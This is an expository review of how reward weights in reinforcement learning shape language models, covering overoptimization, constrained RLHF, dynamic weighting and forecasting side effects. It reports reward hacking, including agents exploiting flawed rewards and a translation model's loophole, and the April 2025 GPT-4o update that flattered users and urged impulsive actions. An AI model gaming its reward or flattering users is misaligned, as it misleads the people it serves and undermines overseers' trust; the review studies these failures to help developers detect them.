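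The fall in syntax was a failure of training. Under the syntax-heavy weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average scores of the model trained with those weights give a reward of only 0.68, while the equal-weight model's give 0.86. The two models' scores also violate the inequality that exact optima obey. A forecast that assumes training finds the best policy could not have predicted this result.

Rombach and colleagues describe what they call policy collapse, in which the model settled into producing similar, poor diagrams whatever the description. They suggest that when one component dominates the reward, the four responses in a group often score too similarly on that component to be ranked usefully.

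Two runs with identical configurations cast doubt on how much of this depends on the weights. Both started from the original Llama and used equal weights, but one scored 0.839 on syntax and the other 0.664, nearly the same as the collapsed run. The number of valid diagrams also differed, at 39 and 88. The same reward therefore led to a similar collapse in one run but not in the other.

Attributing a difference between two trained models to their rewards requires repeated training runs. A statistical test across the 105 descriptions can establish only that those two particular models differ. Rombach and colleagues used such tests to compare pairs of trained models, and for the fine-tuned Llama the test found a highly significant difference in syntax even between the models trained with the two identical rewards.

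Some reported effects look much weaker compared with this noise. Extra weight on readability appeared to lower Llama's syntax score from 0.926 to 0.871, but the other equal-weight run scored 0.869. Rombach and colleagues also conclude that Llama needs fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because it scored 0.926 with fine-tuning and 0.664 without. In the other equal-weight version, the scores were 0.869 and 0.839, although far fewer diagrams were valid without fine-tuning.

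The drop to 0.662 in the fine-tuned Llama is about four times the gap between its two identical runs, so the extra weight on syntax probably contributed. One pair of runs gives too rough a noise estimate to be sure. Rombach and colleagues caution that the gap may also include effects of the separate code.

Qwen's scores varied less between runs with identical rewards, with syntax differing by only 0.012 and 0.020. Extra weight on readability raised readability from about 0.92 to 0.946 when training started from the fine-tuned model, and from 0.904 and 0.920 to 0.938 when it started without fine-tuning. Extra weight on syntax didn't change syntax by more than the noise. Fidelity was slightly lower with extra weight on fidelity from both starting points, but the drops were not much larger than the noise.

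Removing the penalty for invalid outputs had the clearest effect on Qwen. Its syntax score fell by about 0.1 from both starting points, and readability rose. After fine-tuning, the model used nearly the same simple template for every description, and the standard deviation of its syntax score was 0.002. Llama showed no such effect after fine-tuning. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned Llama already produced few invalid outputs, but this doesn't fit their counts. Before reinforcement learning, only 36 of its 105 outputs were valid, compared with 78 for Qwen.

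The effect on Qwen would have been hard to predict from the advantages. Suppose three valid diagrams score 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 and the fourth output is invalid. Under group normalization, the invalid output gets an advantage of −1.73 whether its reward is −1 (with the penalty) or 0 (without it). Removing the penalty increases the difference in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams from 0.05 to 0.11, so quality counts for more, but the calculation gives no reason to expect a single template.

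Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default. They tested only one ratio, 3:1:1, and acknowledge that milder weightings might not fail. Repeated runs at 1.5:1:1 and 2:1:1 would show whether Llama degrades gradually or collapses at some ratio.

### Earlier results on length and on abrupt changes

Reward weights steered a language model more reliably in an earlier experiment. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used PPO to train a T5-large model to answer questions from reference passages, with three reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The researchers kept the accuracy and completeness weights constant and set the relevance weight to 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2, with three runs per setting.

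Compared with the middle setting, answers were 24% shorter at 0.4 and 11% longer at 0.2. This direction makes sense because the relevance model penalized passages that didn't address the question directly. Raising its weight also made the answers less complete and less accurate. The researchers read 30 examples, and 24 followed this pattern.

The steady trend didn't continue down to a relevance weight of zero. A line through the two outer settings predicts that removing the relevance reward would make answers 46% longer than at the middle setting. In a separate test on development questions, removing it made answers 76% longer, and the model copied large parts of the passages. The accuracy trend reversed. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 had raised the share of sentences judged accurate from 76% to 86%, but removing the reward lowered it from 83% to 77%.

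The later GDPO experiments showed that such steering isn't guaranteed. One likely reason for the difference is that relevance and completeness kept competing throughout the 2023 training runs. Neither reward reached its maximum, whereas the length reward in the GDPO experiments did, so the weights still affected the trade-off between them. The 2023 results also don't include the spread between the three runs, although the changes in length are probably too large to be noise.

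In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found abrupt changes in behavior. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control. They compared each flawed reward with a "true" reward representing the designer's goal. They varied the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

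Four of the nine rewards had the right components but the wrong weights. One of them penalized lane changes too little, and the true reward dropped suddenly above a certain network size. Larger networks didn't lower the true reward with the other three, though longer training eventually did in the Atari game.

The remaining abrupt changes came from rewards that measured the wrong quantity or covered only part of the situation. When the reward was average speed instead of commute time, small networks learned to merge cars onto a highway smoothly, but larger networks stopped the merging cars to keep the highway traffic fast.

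The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) later described sharp transitions as a frequent result of a gap between the training reward and the true one. Pan and colleagues saw them with four of the nine flawed rewards they tested, but only one of the four rewards with wrong weights produced one. Their experiments varied the networks, not the reward weights, so the results don't show that a small change in a weight causes a jump. The results are more relevant to whether a sweep on a small model predicts what a larger one will do.

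### Use a small model to forecast a larger one

Sweeps on small models save a lot of compute, but their results may not transfer to larger models. The best test would be to run the same sweep at two model sizes. A few experiments come close by making the same change to the reward at more than one model size. In these, the effect usually has the same direction across sizes but a different magnitude.

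In the How2Everything experiments, removing the length component lengthened answers more in the larger model. In the translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, GRPO raised readability less in the larger Qwen model. A single correction for model size therefore wouldn't work for both.

Liu and colleagues trained three models with equally weighted correctness and length rewards. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME fell by 0.4 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, 2.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter one, and 6.8 points in Qwen3-4B, which is between them in size. With GRPO, it fell by 6.7, 5.2 and 9.1 points respectively. Someone forecasting from the smallest model would have correctly predicted shorter responses and some loss of accuracy in the other two, but with GDPO would have greatly underestimated the loss.

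A model's earlier training can matter even when its size stays the same. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, and trained them on the same responses with the same random rewards. The checkpoints had the same architecture and number of parameters, and their trainable adapters started from identical values. The results still differed. Random rewards are an unusual case, but the experiment suggests that the small model should match the large one in training history as well as family.

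Noise may also depend on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models trained to predict text with different seeds. Larger models diverged early in training and later became more alike, while smaller models diverged and did not become more alike later. If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, a noise estimate from a small model will be too high for a large one. In the diagram experiments, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen varied less under identical rewards than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which fits this pattern, but the two models come from different families.

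A sweep on a small model can also miss an effect entirely if the model isn't capable enough to find a loophole, as with the merging cars. Running the sweep at two or three small sizes gives some warning if a weight's effect grows or changes direction with size, but the behavior could still change abruptly above the largest size tested.

Before relying on a sweep of a small model, a developer can train the large model at the two weights whose results differed most in that sweep. Suppose that cutting a length weight from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of overlong responses by 20 percentage points in the small model and by 8 in the large one. If cutting it from 1 to 0.5 raised the share by 12 points in the small model, scaling by the same ratio predicts an increase of about 5 points in the large one. A third large run at 0.5 would test this prediction, provided that run-to-run noise in the large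 model is well below 5 points.

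## Estimate when more of a reward starts to lower quality

A sweep usually compares models after the same number of steps. If a higher weight produces a worse model, the balance between the components may be bad, or the model may have passed its best point sooner. Rewards only approximate what developers want, so raising a reward often improves a model at first and harms it later. The reward value at which the harm begins is called the proxy point, and training past it is overoptimization. A developer who changes a weight therefore has to forecast both what the new run will produce and when it should stop.

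### How quality rises and falls with one reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for single rewards. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human raters. It labeled pairs of responses, and other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then trained language models on these reward models' scores and tracked the gold model's score, which rose and later fell. With reinforcement learning, its gain over the starting model followed

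gain = d · (A − B log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and A and B are fitted constants.

The gain peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1) and returns to zero at e^(A/B), 2.7 times as far from the start. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly linearly. If quality peaks at step 100, it should return to its starting level near step 270 by this formula.

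Predicting the peak from early measurements is risky. At d = 1 the gain equals A whatever B is, so measurements near that point can't determine B. With A = 1, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 7.4 if B is 0.5, and at 20 if B is 0.4. Gao and colleagues' strongest evidence was for a related formula, which describes drawing n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. They chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

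"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that changing the KL coefficient β didn't alter the relation between divergence and gold score. A larger β made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping it early, although the paper warns that this result may depend on other training settings. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters also peaked at almost the same divergence, so a smaller policy may help locate the peak for a larger one.

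If the reward equals quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, selecting for reward raises quality by less than the reward suggests but never lowers it. A fall in quality therefore requires some other flaw, such as a reward model that gives inaccurate scores to responses unlike its training data.

### Fit one quality surface to two rewards

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the question to composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward component, METEOR, measured overlap with the real next line. The other, intent, was 1 if a classifier put the generated line in the same category as the real one, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

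Quality was an average of six other text metrics, three for overlap with the real line and three for diversity and length. The researchers chose metrics that would rise and then fall as the two rewards increased, and say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a way of locating a peak, but it provides no evidence about where human ratings would peak.

One of their sample dialogues shows how crude the quality score is. A doctor has just told a patient that an examination is needed, so the patient speaks next. The highest-scoring reply is "Do you have any fever?", which is a doctor's question. A reply in which the speaker complains of not feeling good, as a patient might, scores lower.

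To find the proxy points, the researchers did ten training runs without a KL penalty, each rewarding only METEOR or only intent. With either reward, quality rose and then fell. They measured quality 20 times per run, giving 200 combinations of METEOR, intent and quality. They fitted a polynomial surface of degree 10 to these points, with quality as the height, and hid the regions with little data. The highest remaining point differed from the two proxy points found one reward at a time. For later training, they used targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

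None of the ten runs reached the surface's peak, so its location is an extrapolation between the runs that rewarded METEOR and those that rewarded intent. The peak stayed in the same region when the researchers reduced the data to five measurements per run, but those 50 measurements are too few to determine the surface's 66 or more coefficients.

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between the components strongly affects the proxy points, but they didn't vary that correlation. They showed that the joint peak differs from the separate peaks for one pair of rewards, and more than one mechanism could cause that difference.

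### Why separate proxy points can mislead

Suppose two rewards, a and b, affect quality as follows. (The surface is invented.)

quality = a + b − a² − b² − k·ab

When b is 0, quality peaks at a = 0.5, and when a is 0, it peaks at b = 0.5. k sets how much the two rewards interact. If k = 0, the joint peak is at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so the separate proxy points are correct.

With k = 1, each reward makes the other's harm worse, as might happen if both encouraged longer answers. The joint peak is then at 0.33 for each reward, where quality is 0.33. Training both to their separate proxy points gives a quality of only 0.25, no better than training on one reward alone. With k = −1, the rewards help each other. The joint peak moves up to 1 for each reward, so stopping at the separate proxy points would be too early.

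Correlation between the rewards can shift the separate points without moving the joint peak. Suppose k = 0 again, but training on a also raises b by half as much. Quality in that run peaks at a = 0.6 instead of the joint peak's 0.5, because the rise in b also improves quality. A difference between joint and separate proxy points can therefore come from how the rewards jointly affect quality or from how they rise together during training.

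Runs that mix the two rewards would help distinguish these causes because they measure quality in the region between the single-reward runs. Moskovitz and colleagues trained ten such runs to tune a baseline but didn't use them for the surface.

### A new weight also changes when to stop

This example uses the surface with k = 1 and assumes that each reward rises in proportion to its weight and to the number of steps. With both weights at 1, quality peaks after 100 steps. The table shows what happens at other weights.

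| Weights on a and b | Quality at step 100 | Best step | Quality at best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.33 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 129 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.22 | 64 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.00 | 50 | 0.33 |

Doubling the weight on b lowers quality at step 100 by 0.11. Only 0.01 of that loss comes from the worse balance, and the rest comes from training too long. A developer who measured quality only at step 100 would reject a weighting that is almost as good as the original. The developer can avoid this mistake by measuring quality at several checkpoints and comparing each weighting at its best checkpoint.

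In the last row, doubling both weights leaves the balance unchanged and halves the number of steps to the peak, unless group normalization cancels the change.

Early stopping can't fully correct a bad balance. With weights of 1 and 2, b reaches its best value of 0.33 at step 50, when a is still at 0.17. By the time a reaches 0.33, b is at 0.67.

### Set targets instead of weights

Moskovitz and colleagues propose choosing a target score for each component and letting training adjust the weights. In their best version, training maximizes

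−KL(policy ‖ reference policy) + Σ μᵢ(average rᵢ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the target for component i, and μᵢ is its Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises during the run while the component is below its target and falls while the component is above it. Developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value use the same idea.

Suppose the target for intent is 0.48. While the model scores 0.42, the weight on intent grows. If the score rises to 0.52, the weight falls and may become negative, in which case training discourages matching intents. If the target is only a minimum, the weight can't go below zero, and the intent score may keep rising because of the other reward.

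The researchers compared five methods.

| Method | What training maximizes | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of rewards | KL divergence limited |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of rewards to their targets, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each reward at or above its target |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at or below its target; KL divergence limited |
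| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each reward equal to its target |

Over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached higher quality than the other three, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. Intent rose past its target with μ-PPO, which may explain the small difference. All-PPO did worse, probably because its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints push them down, which made its multipliers swing widely. The comparison was reasonably fair to PPO because its weights were the best of ten settings, and finding the targets had also taken ten runs.

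With ξ-PPO, targets 10% above or below the fitted peak gave worse final quality, as did the proxy points found one reward at a time. These runs came close to their targets, so they are better evidence of where the peak is than the fitted surface alone. But they used the same quality score as the fit, so any flaw in that score would affect them too.

ξ-PPO also remained more stable than PPO when the researchers tripled the length of the runs, though they had tuned PPO's weights for the original length. One of the three ξ-PPO runs still became unstable after about twice the original length, and its quality fell as its METEOR score dropped below the target.

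Moskovitz and colleagues warn that using the final multipliers as fixed weights in the next run may not produce the same policy in real training. It would in the closed-form theory, because with a KL penalty the optimal policy for a set of reachable targets is also optimal for some fixed weights.

They also tested a way to find the targets within a single run. The Nelder–Mead algorithm starts with three pairs of targets near the starting model's scores, measures quality at each pair, and repeatedly replaces the worst pair with a new guess. The search run took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten exploratory runs and the final run, and still beat the tuned PPO baseline. The search sometimes settled on targets that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and the range of reachable targets was small enough that one of the first guesses may already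 have been good.

The method also beat PPO with three rewards, using a third as many training steps in total. The added reward was BLEU, one of the six metrics in the original quality score. If the researchers kept that score unchanged, the model trained directly on part of the score used to judge it.

### A constant reward can hide a change in quality

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the constrained method on a larger policy, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. The experiments used one reward at a time, from reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and measured quality with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The constraint kept the training reward near its target, but the gold score continued to change.

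Dai and colleagues compared the constrained method with their own, and they describe its target as an upper limit, whereas ξ-PPO pushes a reward toward its target from above and below. The test may therefore understate what ξ-PPO can do. It still shows that quality may peak at a different proxy score in a new set of runs, even with the same reward model, because a new run can reach the same score with different responses.

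The same experiments suggest that a rise in unsupported tokens can warn of overoptimization without any quality ratings. The researchers trained each reward model to predict the text of its own training data as well as to score responses, and a token was unsupported if this prediction ruled it out. The reward model agreed with the gold model in 76% of comparisons between responses without unsupported tokens, but in only 58% when responses contained them. These tokens became much more common in the runs that overoptimized. Penalizing them let the gold score rise throughout training, although the researchers haven't yet extended this method to several reward models.

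A developer who changes a reward weight could count these tokens in the old and new runs. A sharp increase would be a reason to collect new quality ratings, even if every component score looks normal.

### Weights that follow learning progress

Newer methods also change the weights during training, but most use no target and no measure of quality. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two rules for changing the weights in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* and test them mainly on Qwen3-8B with mathematics problems. The reward combines accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

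Their first rule keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the composite reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front. This should have no effect with standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. Yet GRPO results with and without the rule differed by up to 1.8 percentage points in accuracy and 82 tokens in average length. Unless their version of GRPO omits the division, these differences are a rough estimate of the noise between runs.

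The second rule calculates a separate gradient for each component and raises the weight of components whose gradients are large or point in the same direction as the others'. Starting from equal weights, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, models trained this way averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens, while models trained with three fixed weightings reached 83.0% to 83.6% accuracy with 831 to 861 tokens.

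The learning-rate schedule and other settings may matter as much to this improvement in length as the moving weights do. In the first experiment, which used a constant learning rate, a fixed weighting that favored conciseness and clarity reached 83.7% accuracy, also at 650 tokens. Lu and colleagues found only limited gains with two other models, for which shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

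*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that takes less computation. It weights each component in proportion to the component's standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. For a yes/no component that a share p of responses satisfies, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p), so a component that 10% of responses satisfy gets nine times the weight of one that 90% satisfy.

On a tool-calling benchmark, SAW raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over equal weights, across two model sizes and two normalization rules. It did slightly better than Lu and colleagues' gradient rule in all four comparisons. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, while the gradient rule added 159% to 189%. The researchers averaged four evaluations of each model, but repeated evaluations don't measure the noise between training runs.

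Like SA-MRPO, both rules rely only on the rewards, so neither can detect a proxy point. SAW might even speed up overoptimization. Suppose all responses score about 0.5 on a component, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If 5% of them then exploit a loophole and score 1, the ratio used by SAW rises from 0.04 to 0.21, so the component gains weight just as the model starts to exploit it.

The published tests mostly don't show when more of a reward starts to lower quality. Lu and colleagues evaluated their models on the same three objectives they had trained on. In SAW's summarization experiment, the same language model scored the summaries during training and evaluation. SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO, but some of that gain could come from exploiting any weakness in the scorer. The tool-calling benchmark is a more independent test.

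### What to forecast and how many ratings it takes

With fixed weights, a forecaster has to predict the component scores and the best stopping point. Targets fix the scores in advance if the model can reach all of them together, so the forecaster has to predict whether it can and how good the resulting policy will be, including on behaviors that the quality measure leaves out. With moving weights, the forecaster also has to predict the path of the weights, which depends on what the model learns and can't be predicted from a slope measured at one fixed weighting alone.

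All these forecasts need measurements of true quality. If each measurement consists of 200 human comparisons between a checkpoint and the starting model, the standard error of the win rate is about 3.5 percentage points. Moskovitz and colleagues used 200 measurements for their surface, which would require 40,000 comparisons. Taking five measurements per run would reduce that to 10,000. Their single-run search spends at most an eighth of the run on each pair of targets. If every pair uses its full share, the search needs eight measurements, or 1,600 comparisons.

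Checking a small step away from the reference policy is cheaper. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the change in true quality. Let r be the correlation between the reward and true quality on the reference policy's responses, and let m be the rise in average reward. Quality rises by at least

r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

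Both changes are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved and gives large increases extra weight. The bound is positive when m > √(1 − r²) · √χ².

For a single prompt whose rewards follow a bell curve, the closed-form policy from the KL-penalized objective has χ² = exp(m²) − 1, where m is the rise in average reward in standard deviations. If the correlation between reward and quality is r = 0.6, quality is certain to stay above its starting level until m reaches 0.91. At r = 0.3, this holds only up to 0.43. Quality may keep rising well beyond these points or peak before them, because the bound shows only how long quality stays above its starting level.

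A developer can estimate r for any proposed weights without training, using quality ratings of stored responses from the reference policy. With 400 rated responses, the standard error is about 0.03 at r = 0.6. The same ratings work for every weighting because only the composite reward has to be recalculated. If doubling the brevity weight lowers r from 0.6 to 0.3, the range in which quality can't fall below its starting level shrinks by about half.

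## Forecast behavior that no component scores

A new reward weight can change a behavior even when no reward component measures it. If users tend to give high ratings to answers that praise their ideas, a component based on those ratings scores flattering answers higher on average, so raising its weight makes flattery more common. A brevity component can discourage hedging because expressing uncertainty takes words. By the covariance rule, the direction of a small effect depends on whether responses that show the behavior score higher than other responses to the same prompt. A model's quality ratings can improve while it becomes more flattering or less honest if the rated prompts rarely bring those behaviors out.

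### From a list of behaviors to a forecast

A developer can forecast these side effects from stored responses in four steps:

1. List the behaviors of concern and define each one precisely enough that two people would label a response the same way. Flattery could mean praising the user's work when the user hasn't asked for an opinion. Include prompts that give each behavior a chance to appear, such as questions from users who are mistaken.
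2. Label responses from the current policy for each behavior, without showing the labeler the reward scores.
3. Compute the covariance between each behavior and each component within prompts, and average it over prompts. Multiply by κ and by the planned change in the weight.
4. Write separate probes for behaviors that are too rare to appear in the sample.

The table applies the third step to invented numbers, with κ = 2, the theoretical value for β = 0.5. Each gap is a component's average score on responses with the behavior minus its average score on responses without it. The forecasts are in percentage points.

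| Behavior | Share of responses | Gap in user rating | Effect of +0.2 on user-rating weight | Gap in brevity | Effect of +0.2 on brevity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 20% | +0.25 | +1.6 | −0.10 | −0.6 |
| Hedging | 30% | −0.20 | −1.7 | −0.25 | −2.1 |
| False claim to have checked a source | 2% | +0.40 | +0.3 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Raising the user-rating weight increases false claims by only 0.3 points, but this is the largest relative increase, about 16% compared with 8% for flattery. For small changes, the effects of several edits can be added together, so raising both weights by 0.2 should increase flattery by 1.0 point and reduce hedging by 3.8 points.

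An average over all prompts can hide a side effect. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, reward models favored agreeing with the user's mistake on some prompts and correcting it on others. Suppose a component favors agreement by 0.4 on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.3 on the rest. The average preference for agreement is −0.055, so the overall forecast is slightly less agreement, even though agreement will increase on the 35%. Separate forecasts for different kinds of prompt would show that increase.

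Labeling errors matter most for uncommon behaviors. If a behavior occurs in 1% of responses, and a labeler catches 80% of true cases but wrongly flags 5% of other responses, only about 14% of its flags are correct. If these errors are unrelated to the reward, they shrink the measured covariance between the behavior and the reward to 75% of its true value. Errors related to the reward are worse because they can create a false covariance. For example, a labeler that mistakes long answers for flattery will produce a covariance between flattery and brevity even if there is none.

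### A behavior too rare to sample

A behavior that appears in 1 response in 10,000 is absent from a random sample of 1,000 responses about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000). Suppose responses with the behavior earn 5 more reward than all others, and β = 0.5. The closed-form optimum multiplies the behavior's odds by e^(5/0.5), or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1 in 9,999 to about 2.2 to 1, so the optimal policy shows the behavior in about 69% of responses.

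Most of the increase comes late in training. Without a KL penalty or normalization, stopping early acts like a larger β, so if the behavior appears in 69% of responses at the end of the run, it appears in 0.12% a quarter of the way through, 1.5% at halfway and 15% at three quarters. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain about one example at the quarter mark and 15 at halfway, so labeling fresh samples halfway through can catch the behavior while it is still rare.

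Training also samples many more responses than a forecaster does. A run that scores 59,000 responses, like the PPO runs used to test PoEM, would produce about six examples of the behavior even if it never became more common. Whether six are enough to make it more common depends on how far learning on one prompt carries over to others. Group normalization also limits how strongly each example affects the update. If seven responses in a group of eight tie and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it leads by 5 or by 0.5.

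If a behavior appears in none of 1,000 responses, the developer can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 0.3%. This limits the risk when the weight change is small compared with β. For a component scored from 0 to 1, raising its weight by Δw can multiply the rate of any behavior at the optimum by at most e^(Δw/β). With Δw = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a rate of 0.3% can rise to at most 0.37%. At β = 0.05 the limit is 2.2%. The formula gives no useful limit at β = 0.005, or for a reward model whose scores have no maximum.

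A developer can avoid the sampling problem by deliberately producing the behavior and scoring it. Shapira and colleagues did this for agreement by instructing a model to endorse the user's mistake. For other behaviors, the developer can write examples by hand. Scoring a few English sentences for Japanese readability would have exposed the loophole that the translation model later exploited.

Measuring the reward gap with such a probe matters more than estimating exactly how rare the behavior is. A behavior with a small rate p reaches about half of all responses when its gap is β · ln(1/p). At β = 0.5, that gap is 4.6 for a behavior found in 1 response in 10,000 and 6.9 for one found in 1 in a million, so making the behavior a hundred times rarer raises the required gap by only half. The main weakness of probes is that instructed responses may be more blatant than those the model would produce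 by itself, and so score differently.

If a probe finds a large gap, the developer can add a penalty. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest one that keeps agreement with a false belief from rising above its starting rate. In the notation used here, it is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ the average over correcting ones. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. The same formula gives a penalty of 5 for the rare behavior above, which exactly cancels its extra reward. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. It requires a detector for the behavior, and training may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

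### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a side effect that reached the public. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had kept sycophancy down and that the combined changes weakened that signal's influence. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

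Adding a reward component can reverse whether training encourages or discourages an unscored behavior, even if the old component's weight stays the same. Suppose agreement has a correlation of −0.2 with the primary reward and +0.3 with user feedback, and the two rewards are uncorrelated. (OpenAI has not published such numbers.) With the primary reward alone, training discourages agreement. If the developer adds user feedback with the same standard deviation after weighting as the primary reward, the correlation between agreement and the total reward becomes (−0.2 + 0.3)/√2, or +0.07, so training encourages agreement. If user feedback has half that standard deviation, the correlation is −0.04, and training barely discourages agreement.

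OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch, including those of behavior, generally gave good results, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who received the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they had not been asked to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

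The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward signal also used. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether by being more useful or by flattering people.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

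The account doesn't establish that the feedback signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial individually. It published no ablations (runs with one change left out). Leaving out only the feedback signal would have measured its contribution. OpenAI also gave no reward weights and no sycophancy rates from before and after the update. Without the stored scores, outsiders can't check whether the covariance rule would have predicted the problem.

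### A reward for nerdiness and a habit of mentioning goblins

A later case offers more direct evidence about the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" rose by 52%. The company traced much of the habit to a reward for following the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style. This style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response in this style as in all other responses.

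OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward was higher for the outputs that mentioned them. Applying the covariance rule requires essentially the same comparison, so anyone who had thought to check for these words before training could have seen a warning.

However, the calculation would not have predicted that the habit would spread to other prompts. Training applied the Nerdy reward only to prompts that asked for the Nerdy style, so the covariance on all other prompts was zero. Yet creature words increased on those prompts by nearly the same proportion. A forecaster therefore also needs to do a short training run and test the checkpoint on prompts to which the changed reward doesn't apply.

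Later training can spread a habit further. OpenAI found many creature words in the example responses used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, so the published results don't isolate the effect of removing the reward.

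Few developers would think to check whether a model mentions goblins too often. To find behaviors they haven't thought to check for, developers can rank the stored responses to each prompt by how much the proposed change raises their reward, then look for words and habits that are more common near the top. Testing 10,000 words with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 by chance, so each finding needs a second test on new prompts. Someone should also read the examples to see whether the word is used legitimately. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

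### Forecasts from training data

Researchers have also tried to predict unintended changes from a dataset before training on it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* looks at values, meaning the considerations a model favors when a question has no single right answer. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) uses a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. For preference data, the method has three steps:

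1. For each pair in the dataset, subtract the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, and average the differences over the dataset.
2. Build a direction for each value in the same way, from example responses that express the value strongly or weakly.
3. Measure how far the dataset's average difference points in each value's direction, and rank the values by the result. The forecast is that values near the top will gain most from training.

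*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels on the same approach, forecast how DPO would change the values of Olmo-3-7B. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. The 2026 work covered more models and datasets and called its overall results somewhat inconclusive. Values associated with refusing requests tend to move together, so a forecaster who knew only whether refusals would increase could get much of the ranking right.

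Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four base models toward 49 values, one at a time, using both DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. They then used dilemmas between two values to measure how each model's support for 66 values had changed. The best activation-based forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while forecasts based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions reached only 0.05. A method of this kind could have reached at most about 0.89, because it assumes that training on honesty affects kindness as much as training on kindness affects honesty.

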